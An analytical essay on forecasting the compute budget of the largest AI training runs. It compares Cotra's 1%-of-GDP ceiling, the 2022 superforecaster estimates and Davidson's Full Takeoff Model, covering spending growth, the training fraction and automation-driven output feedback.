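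Her Manhattan Project figure also looks high. The source Carey quotes gives the project's cost as $2 billion over three years, or nearly 1% of American GDP in 1945. Stine's total is only slightly higher, at $2.2 billion over five fiscal years. Carey then treats the 1% as if the government had spent it all in one year.

Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP covers only the compute for the final training run. By her ratio, the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much, or 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. If a country saved up for a single run, the natural comparison would be the total cost of a past megaproject, such as Apollo's 2.4%. A project the size of Apollo would leave between 0.24% and 1.2% for the final run, and one the size of the Manhattan Project would leave between 0.1% and 0.5%. On this evidence, 1% is near the top of what a government has been willing to pay for.

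Cotra's original prices were for renting chips. In the earlier example of a $3 billion cluster, four months' rent was a quarter of the purchase price. At that ratio, a four-month training run costing 1% of GDP would use chips worth 4% of GDP. Someone would have to buy those chips, though they would remain useful after the run.

Private investors have spent much more than governments when they expected to make money. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) equates the British railway boom of the 1830s with about $2 trillion of investment in the United States at the time of writing, when US GDP was roughly $15 trillion. It equates the larger boom of the 1840s with $4–5 trillion, which is 27% to 33% of a year's output if Odlyzko had the same GDP in mind, or around 6% a year over the roughly five years the boom lasted. Almost all the money came from individuals. At the boom's height, they were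 investing twice as much in infrastructure as the country spent on its military, according to The Property Chronicle.

The American railway and telecoms figures come from a weaker source, a blog post by the investor Tunguz, *Just how much are we spending on AI?* He also gives 0.9% for the Manhattan Project in 1945, more than twice Stine's peak, so his list probably mixes totals with single years. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) measures booms more consistently, by how much investment rose as a share of GDP. It puts AI-related investment in the United States at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025, half the rise in information technology investment during the 1990s dot-com boom. Japan's 1980s commercial property boom and Australia's later mining boom were both more than five times as large as the AI boom, relative to GDP.

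Private companies in a winner-take-most race can spend more than the technology justifies. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI investment as such a race and finds it about 1.5 times the efficient level. A ceiling based on what a government would prudently spend might therefore be too low for competing companies.

Still, the railway investors paid for thousands of miles of track laid by many companies, while a training run is one project by one developer. If the AI industry spent 5% of American GDP, the largest run would need a fifth of that money to reach Cotra's ceiling of 1%. The four largest buyers plan to spend the equivalent of 2.3% of American GDP in 2026. A run at the ceiling would take over 40% of that, whereas recent runs have taken a fraction of a percent. The investment booms make it look possible for compute spending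 to reach several percent of GDP, but they are no reason to expect a single run to reach 1% unless spending becomes far more concentrated than it is now.

### What did the 2022 tournament predict?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on existential risk and related subjects, and 80 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments and updated their forecasts. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About thirty superforecasters answered it.

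Hadshar, working with the institute, put their median answers into Cotra's model.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute needed, from better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
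| Chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| The same by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

With the superforecasters' numbers, the model's median date for transformative AI moves to about 2090, compared with 2050 in Cotra's original report and 2040 in her revision. This shift reflects all the replaced inputs, including faster algorithmic progress, which alone would make the date earlier, but Hadshar found that the doubling time of spending made the largest difference. An 8.4-year doubling time takes the largest run from $35 million in 2024 to only about $300 million in 2050. On Cotra's path, spending has reached the ceiling by then, at around $420 billion, or 1,400 times as much. The different halving times for hardware prices produce a gap of only about fifteenfold over the same period.

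Cotra's 1% ceiling hardly matters at the superforecasters' pace, because the largest training run in 2100 would cost less than $20 billion, about a hundredth of what the ceiling would then allow.

The superforecasters did not predict the 2090 date themselves. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. They probably rejected much of the model, including its estimates of how much compute would be enough for transformative AI.

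The two sides reached such different spending figures mainly because many of the tournament's forecasters multiplied the current cost of a large run by a modest factor, while Cotra started with what a company could eventually afford and worked backwards. Some of the forecasters said that costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for years, that Meta and Google were cutting costs, and that a shortage of training text would keep models small.

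The first test of these forecasts was the cost of the largest training run in 2024 and 2025. In 2023, Hadshar's comparison found that the superforecasters' median of $35 million was already too low, though it was unclear whether Cotra's $1 billion would be any closer. GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, which was 11 times the superforecasters' median, while Cotra's figure was 2.5 times the actual cost. Cotra was therefore closer by ratio, which is the better measure for spending that grows by multiplication, although the superforecasters were closer in dollars, missing by $365 million against her $600 million. GPT-4.5 also cost more than the $70 million upper end of the superforecasters' range for 2024, and more than their medians imply for 2050.

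Cotra's spending forecast was too high unless somebody secretly spent $1 billion on a training run. But she forecast that spending would double every six months up to 2025, or quadruple each year, which is about how fast it grew between PaLM and GPT-4.5. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also finds that she was close on spending growth. It attributes her forecast date being too late mostly to algorithms, which improved about threefold a year, while she had assumed roughly 30%.

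None of this tests the ceiling, because spending would not reach it until the 2040s on Cotra's path. A developer could match her figures for the 2020s exactly even if her 1% ceiling were wrong by a factor of ten. However, one of her supporting guesses already looks cautious. She expected an AI company to be able to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by about 2040, and Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, though not all of it is for AI.

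### Growth that the ceiling leaves out

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster (AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021). Yet her ceiling on training budgets grows at 3% a year until 2100, even if AI speeds up economic growth before then.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the model estimates when somebody could first afford to train a transformative system, and the economy has no reason to grow ten times faster until that system exists. Later changes to the budget can't affect that date.

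Cotra's model ties the spending ceiling to the size of the economy and assumes a fixed growth rate, so the ceiling could be too low if AI speeds up growth before it becomes transformative. A system that can do a fifth of the work in an economy is not transformative by Cotra's definition, but it could raise output and earn its developer a lot of money. Suppose such systems lift growth from 3% to 7% for ten years. The ceiling would end up 46% higher than in Cotra's model, a difference of only about a year of spending growth at her two-year doubling time. If growth rose to 30% instead, the ceiling would be about 100 times as high as in her model after a decade. The error from assuming fixed growth is therefore small if AI's economic effects stay modest until late, but large if they build up over many years before the first transformative system.

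A successful AI industry might also raise the percentage, because investors who have watched AI take over part of the economy may be willing to commit much more. A few participants in the tournament recognized this. One gave an extremely high forecast for the largest run because AI could cause explosive economic growth.

Davidson points out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that hardware and algorithms in Cotra's model also improve at steady rates, so AI never speeds up the research that makes it cheaper. His own model sets a higher ceiling on spending and lets automation affect both research and output.

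## How does the Full Takeoff Model forecast compute spending?

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model lets the largest training run cost up to 1% of gross world product (GWP), four times Cotra's ceiling. It calculates spending on that run by multiplying world spending on FLOP by the training fraction, the share that goes to the run. Each of these two factors has its own growth rate and ceiling. Spending grows faster after "wake-up", the point at which governments and investors see AI's economic potential.

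The model simulates the future in small time steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, then how many tasks AI can do, and updates spending, hardware and software for the next step. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs and see the results. The table gives Davidson's best guesses for spending, as continuous growth rates.

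| | Yearly growth before wake-up | Yearly growth after wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on FLOP | about 20% | 22% | 10% of GWP |
| Training fraction | about 55% until 2030, then none | 75% | 10% |
| Spending on the largest run | about 75% until 2030, then the same as world spending | 97%, then 22% once the training fraction reaches its ceiling | 1% of GWP |

The rates before wake-up follow from forecasts in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson expected world spending on graphics processors to grow about fivefold by 2030, and the cost of the largest training run to grow about 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion. Counting from 2022, those are growth rates of 20% and 75%, and the difference is the growth rate of the training fraction.

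Wake-up therefore barely changes the growth of world spending. It mainly affects the training fraction, especially if it comes after 2030, when growth in spending on the largest run would jump from roughly 20% to 97%.

### What triggers wake-up?

Davidson argued that investors were badly underestimating AI. He put yearly sales of AI chips at about $20 billion, out of $550 billion for the whole chip industry, yet he thought AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output well before it could do everything people do. He expected governments, technology companies and armed forces to invest as fast as they could once they understood this. They would have to notice once AI was producing that much, but he thought impressive demonstrations would probably convince them much earlier.

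Davidson sets wake-up in the simulation to occur when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year and there were enough chips to replace everyone doing the task. He estimates that automating 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, so 6% would be worth about $3 trillion.

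The 6% is a guess, and it is hard to check because it refers to what AI could do, which neither the industry's revenue nor a survey of how many companies use AI measures directly. Investors might also react to something else. Davidson notes that scaling up training runs could itself cause wake-up, although in the model wake-up is what causes spending to rise.

In the model, wake-up also changes the growth rates of spending suddenly, but spending itself doesn't jump to a new level, as it might if several governments announced large programmes in the same year. Davidson worries about this omission for research on computer hardware, where a one-off jump in spending would bring better chips sooner.

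Research spending also grows faster after wake-up. Its annual growth rises from about 4% to 17% for hardware and from about 20% to 25% for software. This spending affects how much computation a training budget can buy, though it isn't part of that budget. The effect on hardware is slow because progress depends on all the research done so far, and that total takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year.

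### Where does the 22% come from?

Davidson assumes that after wake-up there is plenty of money for chips and the limit is how fast the industry can make them. He looked for cases that might indicate how fast chip production can grow when everyone is trying to expand it. His estimate ignores rising chip prices.

| Comparison | Growth rate | Range Davidson took from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
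| Revenue of the chip industry | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 5–20% | Demand was much weaker than it would be after wake-up |
| Revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15–30% | One company can take staff and customers from its rivals |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% | Munitions are far simpler to make than chips |
| Time to build a chip factory (2 to 5 years) | 14–35% | 10–25% | The number of factories may not double in the time it takes to build one |

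The growth rates in the last row come from treating the construction time as a doubling time. If the number of factories doubles every five years, it grows at ln 2 / 5, or 14% a year, and doubling every two years gives 35%. Davidson imagines the staff of each existing factory helping to build another while training people to run it, an assumption he admits feels aggressive.

He found the industry's revenue the least informative and dropped it. The midpoints of the other three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%.

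The result doesn't depend much on any single comparison, since leaving out one of the three gives between 20% and 24%. It depends more on how Davidson turned the growth rates into ranges. Averaging the midpoints of the original growth rates for the three comparisons gives 26%. Davidson went lower partly because American munitions output, which grew by as much as 80% a year, started from a low base. Much of the wartime expansion also came from refitting existing factories, which won't work for advanced chips. And he doubted that TSMC's output could keep growing at 30% for long without faster hiring. Its capital expenditure was growing at 35%, which suggests that its higher revenue came from real expansion and not just higher prices, but its workforce was growing at only 8%.

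He would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%. Over ten years, world spending would grow 2.7-fold at 10%, ninefold at 22% and 55-fold at 40%.

Davidson gave little weight to the AI chip market's growth of about 30% because AI chips were probably taking factory space from other chips. That can't continue once most factories are making AI chips.

### Why stop at 10% of world output?

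Davidson derives the ceiling on world compute spending from the share of world output that goes to pay people for their work, which is about 60%. If AI came to play the role that human brains play now, the world might spend a similar share on renting the chips that AI runs on. Davidson sets the ceiling lower, at 10%, because running AI has other costs, and because the world might pay less for AI than it now pays for people, for example if shortages of physical inputs held production back.

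The wage bill is a sensible starting point, but the reduction from 60% to 10% is a judgement, and 5% or 30% would be about as easy to defend. The argument also applies to an economy that has already automated its cognitive work, whereas the model uses the ceiling throughout. This matters little, because AI in the simulations usually becomes able to do all cognitive tasks before spending reaches 10%.

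Davidson's documents give inconsistent figures for the maximum share of world output spent on AI compute. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives 10%, but introduces its explanation of that figure with the question "Why 30%?" A footnote multiplies 30% by the 10% ceiling on the training fraction and concludes that one run could cost 3% of world output. The 30% is probably left over from an earlier draft. Davidson's summary puts the limit for a single run at about 1% of world output, which fits 10% × 10%.

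The old 30% ceiling also seems to explain why the longer report caps hardware research spending at 3% of GWP while the summary caps it at 1%. Davidson derived the 3% from chip sales of $30 trillion a year, which is that ceiling in dollars. He divided by six, which he took to be the current ratio of chip sales to research spending, and then halved the result because it was more than twice what the world spends on all research. But $550 billion in sales and $70 billion in research give a ratio of about eight. Dividing the 10% ceiling by eight gives 1.3% of GWP, close to the summary's figure.

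A single training run at 1% of GWP would cost about $1.3 trillion today. Davidson agreed that the earlier figure of 3% was "a lot", but pointed out that AI would by then be producing tens of trillions of dollars a year. A developer in that position could pay for a trillion-dollar run out of revenue.

### How much can the training fraction grow?

Davidson thinks the largest training run could realistically use at most 10% of the computation that the world's chips can do in a year. In 2022 the largest publicly known run used between 0.001% and 0.01%, depending on which chips one counts, so there was room for that share to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

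He expected much of the room to raise the training fraction to disappear by 2030. If spending on the largest run grows 400-fold while world spending grows fivefold, the training fraction grows 80-fold, which leaves room for one to two more orders of magnitude. The full model uses the narrower count of chips and typically has about one order of magnitude left. After 2030, it keeps the training fraction constant until wake-up.

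The more room remains, the more abruptly training runs can grow, because a developer can use that room without waiting for new factories. Davidson describes a scenario in which a company arranges to buy most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and trains a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it. If going from moderately useful AI to AI that can do everything takes only a hundredfold increase, that one purchase would be enough. Larger training runs now would therefore make later progress less sudden by using up the room early. Davidson doesn't conclude that developers should scale up faster, since doing so could also bring wake-up forward and leave less time for safety work.

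A training fraction of 10% would probably take a merger, a government project or a developer that pulls well ahead of the others, and whoever did the training run would have to stop serving customers and running experiments for months. OpenAI's committed compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, which is 7% to 15% of what the four largest buyers are spending on AI, depending on how much of their capital expenditure one counts. If OpenAI used all its compute for a single four-month training run, the training fraction would be roughly 2% to 5%. The true figure could be higher, because this again compares a bill for compute with purchases of equipment.

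To estimate the speed of growth, Davidson started from 2012 to 2018, when compute in the largest training runs grew at 210% a year. He subtracted 30 percentage points for cheaper computation and 30 for growth in world spending, which left 150% for the training fraction, or a tenfold increase every 18 months. He expected slower growth after wake-up because it is hard to spread one training run efficiently over many more chips. He could imagine anything from a hundredfold increase in one year to a tenfold increase in four.

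Davidson's documents disagree on whether his best guess within that range is 75% (tenfold every three years) or about 110% (tenfold every two years). For anyone reusing the model's numbers, 75% is the better choice, because the 97% total is based on it and Davidson's summary gives three years for a tenfold rise. The summary also mentions threefold yearly growth, but that figure may originally have described spending on the whole run, which grows 2.6-fold a year at 97%.

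### A worked example

Suppose that at wake-up GWP is $100 trillion and world spending on FLOP is $100 billion. The training fraction is 1%, so the largest run costs $1 billion and the fraction can grow tenfold before it reaches its ceiling. GWP grows at 3%.

At 75% annual growth, the training fraction takes ln 10 / 0.75, or 3.1 years, to rise tenfold. World spending grows at 22% over the same period, so spending on the largest run grows at 75% + 22% = 97% and rises by a factor of e^(0.97 × 3.07), or about 20. A factor of ten comes from the training fraction and a factor of about two from world spending. After that, only world spending grows, and the cost of the largest run doubles about every three years.

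| Years after wake-up | World spending on FLOP | Training fraction | Cost of the largest run | Run as a share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion | 0.001% |
| 1 | $125 billion | 2.1% | $2.6 billion | 0.003% |
| 2 | $155 billion | 4.5% | $7 billion | 0.007% |
| 3.1 | $197 billion | 10% | $20 billion | 0.02% |
| 10 | $900 billion | 10% | $90 billion | 0.07% |
| 24 | $21 trillion | 10% | $2.1 trillion | 1% |

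The cost of the training run takes three years to grow from 0.001% of GWP to 0.02%, and another 21 years to reach 1%. If the training fraction could grow a hundredfold, the initial fast phase would last about six years instead of three and raise the cost of the run by a factor of nearly 400.

In this example, using 110% instead of 75% never changes the cost of the run by much more than a factor of two, and makes no difference from the fourth year on. At 110%, the training fraction reaches its 10% ceiling after 2.1 years, when the run costs about $16 billion instead of $7.6 billion. The slower path reaches the same ceiling a year later.

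### Does the 22% apply to dollars or to a share?

It is also unclear whether spending grows 22% a year in dollars or as a share of world output, an ambiguity that is less visible but has longer-lasting effects. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives 22% as the growth rate of world spending in dollars. In explaining the full model, however, Davidson says that the share of world output spent on the largest run grows about threefold a year at first and later doubles about every three years. Doubling every three years is also growth of about 22% a year, but because it applies to the share, spending in dollars would also rise with GWP.

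There are three ways to read this. The table compares them once the training fraction has reached its ceiling.

| Reading | Growth in dollars if GWP grows at 3% | Growth in dollars if GWP grows at 7% | Increase over ten years at 3% | Increase over ten years at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars always grow at 22% | 22% | 22% | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| The share grows at 19%, which makes 22% in normal times | 22% | 26% | 9-fold | 13-fold |
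| The share grows at 22% | 25% | 29% | 12-fold | 18-fold |

The first reading can't be right for the full model, because under it faster growth in GWP would have no effect on spending until spending reached the ceiling. The third reading best fits the wording of the summary, but the second best fits the evidence, since TSMC's revenue and wartime munitions were growing in absolute terms and not as shares of output.

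While the economy grows normally, the second and third readings differ by only three percentage points, far less than the uncertainty about the 22%. The choice between a fixed dollar rate and a share matters much more once automation speeds up economic growth. If chip factories are the bottleneck, it isn't obvious that a richer world could build them faster, though AI that raises overall output would presumably raise chip factories' output too.

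### Has spending grown at 22%?

Spending on AI compute has grown several times faster than 22% since Davidson published the model in 2023. The combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta is set to rise 82% in 2026, a continuous growth rate of 60%. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 implies another 45%. Both rates are above the 40% that would have surprised Davidson.

Those budgets cover more than AI, and they go back only to 2025. A longer comparison can start from Davidson's estimate of $20 billion in yearly AI chip sales, treated as a figure for 2022. Growth of 22% a year would have brought that to $48 billion by 2026. The low estimate of the four companies' AI spending in 2026 is $335 billion, which implies growth of 70% a year. This overstates the growth in chips, because the $335 billion also pays for buildings and power equipment. If only half of it goes on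 chips, the rate is 53%. If a chip of given quality has also doubled in price, a change that Davidson's 22% excludes by design, the number of chips has still grown at 36% a year. So even on unfavourable assumptions, growth has been near the top of his range.

The explanation may be the one Davidson gave for disregarding the AI chip market. When AI chips made up less than 4% of all chip sales, their makers could expand by taking over factory capacity from other products, without the industry growing much. At 60% growth, going from 4% to 100% takes about five and a half years, and AI chips can't take all the capacity because phones and cars need chips too. Once AI chips have taken the capacity they can, AI compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds factories, and Davidson's comparisons become relevant again. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is already larger than the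 chip industry's total revenue when he wrote, although much of it doesn't go on chips.

Recent growth is therefore better evidence of the level from which the slower phase will start than of how fast that phase will be. If the four companies' $745 billion is taken as world spending, the compute share is 0.58%, and it would take 15 years to reach 10% at Davidson's pace, or less than six at the pace of the past year.

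Spending on the largest run is also ahead of Davidson's forecast. Growing at 75% from $10 million in 2022, it would have reached about $75 million by the end of 2024, but GPT-4.5's final run cost around $400 million. If OpenAI's largest run this year costs between $1.3 billion and $3 billion, the training fraction is between 0.2% and 0.9% and could grow only about 10 to 60 times before reaching its ceiling. Davidson expected that much room to remain in 2030, so developers may have reached this point four years early.

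It is hard to say whether wake-up has already happened. In the model, AI must first be able to automate 6% of cognitive tasks, and nobody measures that share. But companies are clearly investing faster than the model assumes they would before wake-up. Either AI has already passed the threshold, or investors needed less evidence than Davidson assumed.

### Spending without a profit motive

Davidson lists as a limitation that nobody in the model invests to make money, and he calls his rules for investment before and after wake-up "hacky assumptions". He mentions that funding might come from AI companies reinvesting revenue or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations, but he models neither and estimates only the overall growth rate of investment.

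If AI can do a tenth of all cognitive work, spending in the model grows at the same rate whether two companies sell that AI and keep large profits or dozens compete until the price barely covers the cost of the chips. The model's spending rules also don't slow investment if interest rates rise or investors lose money on the previous generation of chips.

Davidson's assumption about factories is a partial defence, because if buyers want more chips than the industry can make, somewhat higher or lower profits won't change how many it makes. This holds only while expected profits keep demand above supply. If AI companies produce enormous value but capture little of it, they could struggle to raise money for training runs costing more than a few billion dollars, even if everyone is convinced that AI is important. Spending would then stall far below the ceiling because of limited funding rather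 than limited chip production.

Davidson's comparisons could also understate how fast investors would build factories. Those who expect very large profits might pay to build much faster, by bidding for scarce engineers and equipment or by building before the demand exists. *GATE* allows for this by making rapid expansion of compute costly instead of fixing its growth rate, so investment can speed up when the expected return justifies the extra cost.

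## How does automation raise output, and output the training budget?

A larger training run produces an AI model that can do more kinds of work. When businesses use it, world output rises, and the same share of output then pays for an even larger run. The extra output also pays for more chips to run trained models, so more copies of them can work on each automated task. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes this loop.

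The feedback loop between automation and output adds little to training budgets while AI compute spending can still rise as a share of output. Once that share can rise no further, the loop matters far more. How much more depends on how fast an automated economy can grow, which economists and AI forecasters dispute.

### How automated tasks add up to output

The model treats production as a long list of tasks. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the same type of equation governs goods and services, hardware research and software research. Economists call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Leaving out machines and buildings for now, it is:

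Y = [x · a^ρ + (1 − x) · h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and x, the automated fraction, is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI performs. AI produces an amount a on each of its tasks, and people produce h on each of theirs. The units are chosen so that h equals 1 before automation, which means output also starts at 1.

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At ρ = 1, it can do so completely. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcest task limits output. For example, a city with unlimited architects' drawings would still need builders. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), which is two thirds at Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5. At that value, if a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, the economy uses only about 7% more of it.

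Suppose AI takes over a fraction x of the tasks. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, so human output on each of those rises to h = 1/(1 − x). If AI does half the tasks, for example, people have twice as much time for the other half. AI must produce at least as much on its tasks as people would have, or businesses wouldn't have handed the tasks over. In the least favourable case, a also equals 1/(1 − x), every task has the same output, and:

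Y = 1/(1 − x)

In the most favourable case, there are so many AI workers that a is practically unlimited. Because ρ is negative, a^ρ shrinks to zero and only the human term is left:

Y = [(1 − x) · (1 − x)^(−ρ)]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so the upper bound is the cube of the lower one.

| Automated fraction | Output multiplied by at least | If AI produces ten times as much per task as people | Output multiplied by at most |
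|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 17 | 64 |

The upper bound is very sensitive to ρ. With 75% of tasks automated, it falls from 64 at ρ = −0.5 to 16 at ρ = −1 and 8 at ρ = −2, and Davidson considers the evidence for his choice of −0.5 only weakly relevant. The true value could also fall below the lower bound, which assumes that people who lose their tasks are immediately just as productive at other ones. Davidson lists this assumption among the model's limitations.

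### The limit from physical capital

Neither people nor AI can do the work of a crane or a warehouse. The Full Takeoff Model therefore gives a fixed part of all tasks to physical capital, and the *Takeoff speeds report* puts that part at half. If the same ρ governs the trade-off between capital K and total cognitive output H, then:

GWP = [0.5 · K^ρ + 0.5 · H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All quantities again start at 1. With unlimited cognitive output and no additional capital, GWP rises to 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 4 at ρ = −0.5. The *Takeoff speeds report* also gives a limit of about 4, while Davidson gives about 6 in his summary and calls it a wild guess. The formula gives 5.7 at ρ = −0.4, so a small change in ρ, which is poorly known, would be enough to explain the difference.

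With capital held fixed, the gains are much smaller than in the table. Automating 20% of cognitive tasks multiplies GWP by 1.1 to 1.4, automating 50% by 1.4 to 2.2, and automating 75% by 1.8 to 3.2. The lowest of these figures, an 11% gain, is close to Davidson's rough estimate that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add $10 trillion a year to a $100 trillion world economy.

A richer economy can build more machines, so the limit rises over time. But each of these gains happens only once. If AI took ten years to automate half of all cognitive tasks, it would add roughly 3 to 8 percentage points to annual growth during those years. Growth would then fall back unless AI took over more tasks, AI workers multiplied or the capital stock expanded.

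For growth rates, the *Takeoff speeds report* uses a simpler version of the model in which ρ is practically zero, so that scarce tasks hold output back less. AI's contribution to GWP growth is then 0.5 × x × the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and AI does 60% of cognitive tasks, AI adds 30 percentage points to growth. (At full automation the formula gives 50 points, though the report has GWP growing at 63%. Growth in capital could account for the rest.)

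### What faster growth does to the budget

The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that each extra percentage point of output growth adds a percentage point to the growth of compute spending. Davidson considers this conservative because demand for chips would be so strong that AI would probably speed up chip factories more than the rest of the economy.

The table shows how different rates of GWP growth affect the budget for the largest training run. The last three columns use Davidson's rates for the period after wake-up and assume that the share of output spent on the run follows the same path at every rate of GWP growth. All rates are continuously compounded.

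| GWP growth | Budget after ten years at a fixed share | Budget growth while the training fraction is rising | Budget growth while only the compute share is rising | Budget growth at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.35 times | 97% | 22% | 3% |
| 5% | 1.65 times | 99% | 24% | 5% |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 104% | 29% | 10% |
| 30% | 20 times | 124% | 49% | 30% |

A rise in GWP growth from 3% to 10% would be the biggest change in the world economy since industrialisation, but it barely changes the figures in the third column. Output growth of 10% accounts for a tenth of the budget's growth while the training fraction is rising, and for all of it once the fraction reaches its ceiling.

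If the largest training run of 2026 costs between $1.3 billion and $3 billion, the budget for such a run could grow roughly 400- to 1,000-fold before reaching Davidson's ceiling of 1% of gross world product. Output growth alone would take about 60 years to multiply the budget by 400 at 10% a year, or about 20 years at 30%. So for someone forecasting the training runs of the next ten years, getting the share right usually matters more than getting economic growth right. The exception is growth near 30%, which would matter at any stage.

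To sustain the feedback loop, a bigger training budget also has to automate enough additional work. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10³² effective FLOP and all of them after one of 10³⁶. If the remaining tasks are spread evenly over those four orders of magnitude, each doubling of the budget automates another 6% of all cognitive tasks.

Suppose output doubles when AI already does half of the cognitive work. The training budget then doubles, and AI's share of that work rises from 50% to 56%. With fixed capital, this raises output by only another 5% to 10%. Even if capital grows in step with output, the gain is only 14% to 47%, so each round of the loop is smaller than the one before. The loop can sustain itself only late in the process. Once AI does 75% of tasks, with unlimited AI workers and capital keeping pace, a doubling of output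 can lead to more than another doubling.

### The loop through research

AI can also speed up its own development even if GWP and training budgets don't grow. If it automates part of the research on algorithms and chips, the same budget buys more effective compute, and the next model can automate more research.

The research loop is stronger than the output loop because research has been so productive. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For algorithms he uses 1.25 doublings, half of what the data suggested, because progress on the best-measured problem was probably faster than progress towards general AI will be. Once AI does all the software research, any figure above one means that each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even with no new chips, because each doubling also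 doubles the number of AI researchers that the existing chips can run. Better chip designs take longer to have an effect because factories have to produce the new chips first.

Capital also limits research less than it limits the production of goods and services. It does half of the tasks in that production, 30% in hardware research and none in software research, although computing experiments could play a similar role in software research. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that automation contributes more to software and hardware progress than rising human investment does once AI performs about 25% of cognitive tasks. For spending on compute, the threshold is about 45%. Both figures would be somewhat higher with a negative ρ.

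Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. In his best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years with rising investment alone. Adding AI automation of research and production shortens it to about 5 years. Across thousands of model runs with varying inputs, the median was about 3 years. The table shows doubling times from those runs, and each figure is a separate median.

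| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of GWP | Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

Ten years before full automation, GWP is growing at its ordinary 3%. Five years before, it is growing at 8%, a rate that would raise the training budget by half over those five years if the budget's share of GWP stayed fixed. Growth reaches 30% only about two years before full automation, which leaves little time for a richer economy to fund much larger training runs. Davidson points out that even these figures probably exaggerate GWP growth, because the model has no delay between developing an AI system and using it throughout the economy.

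Most of the reduction from 12 years to 5 therefore probably comes from research. Davidson's list of the seven inputs that matter most for takeoff speed supports this. It includes the returns to software research and the bottlenecks in research, but not how strongly output responds to automation.

### Could growth become explosive?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive if GWP in one year is more than 30% above its previous peak. They think widespread automation followed by such growth this century is about as likely as not. Many economists expect far less. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* cites Acemoglu (2024) for the view that AI will bring a few percentage points of growth at best, comparable to earlier general-purpose technologies.

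The same production function can give a small or a large rise in output. If AI automates 5% of cognitive tasks over ten years and capital stays fixed, output rises by 3% to 8% in total, or less than one percentage point a year. If AI automates nearly all cognitive tasks within a few years, output could quadruple before a shortage of capital stopped further growth. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many tasks AI will automate and how soon, which are questions outside growth theory.

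Rapid automation is one of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments for explosive growth, although they accept that the surge might be temporary. With a fixed capital stock, a fourfold rise in output equals about five years of growth at 30%.

The case for lasting explosive growth starts from the fact that ideas can be shared. A new design for a machine can improve every machine in the world at no extra cost. In the past, economies could add machines quickly, but not people. If AI can replace workers, investment can expand the whole workforce, including researchers. More output then pays for more AI systems that do research, and their ideas raise output again.

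The result depends on how hard new ideas are to find and on how much output rises when machines and AI workers double. Using an estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the difficulty of finding ideas, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth keeps accelerating if output is proportional to those inputs raised to a power above 0.68, which means that doubling them raises output by more than 60%. The gain would naturally be 100%. Scarce land or energy could lower it, but would have to lower it to about 60% to stop the acceleration. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI speeds up research only on algorithms and chips, so the model leaves this mechanism out. Davidson expects the omission to matter little at first because new technology takes years to raise output.

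Even without new ideas, AI workers could multiply quickly if they are cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If software used that computing power as well as the brain does, an economy that invested 20% of its output, a normal saving rate for a Western country, could grow at 30% a year.

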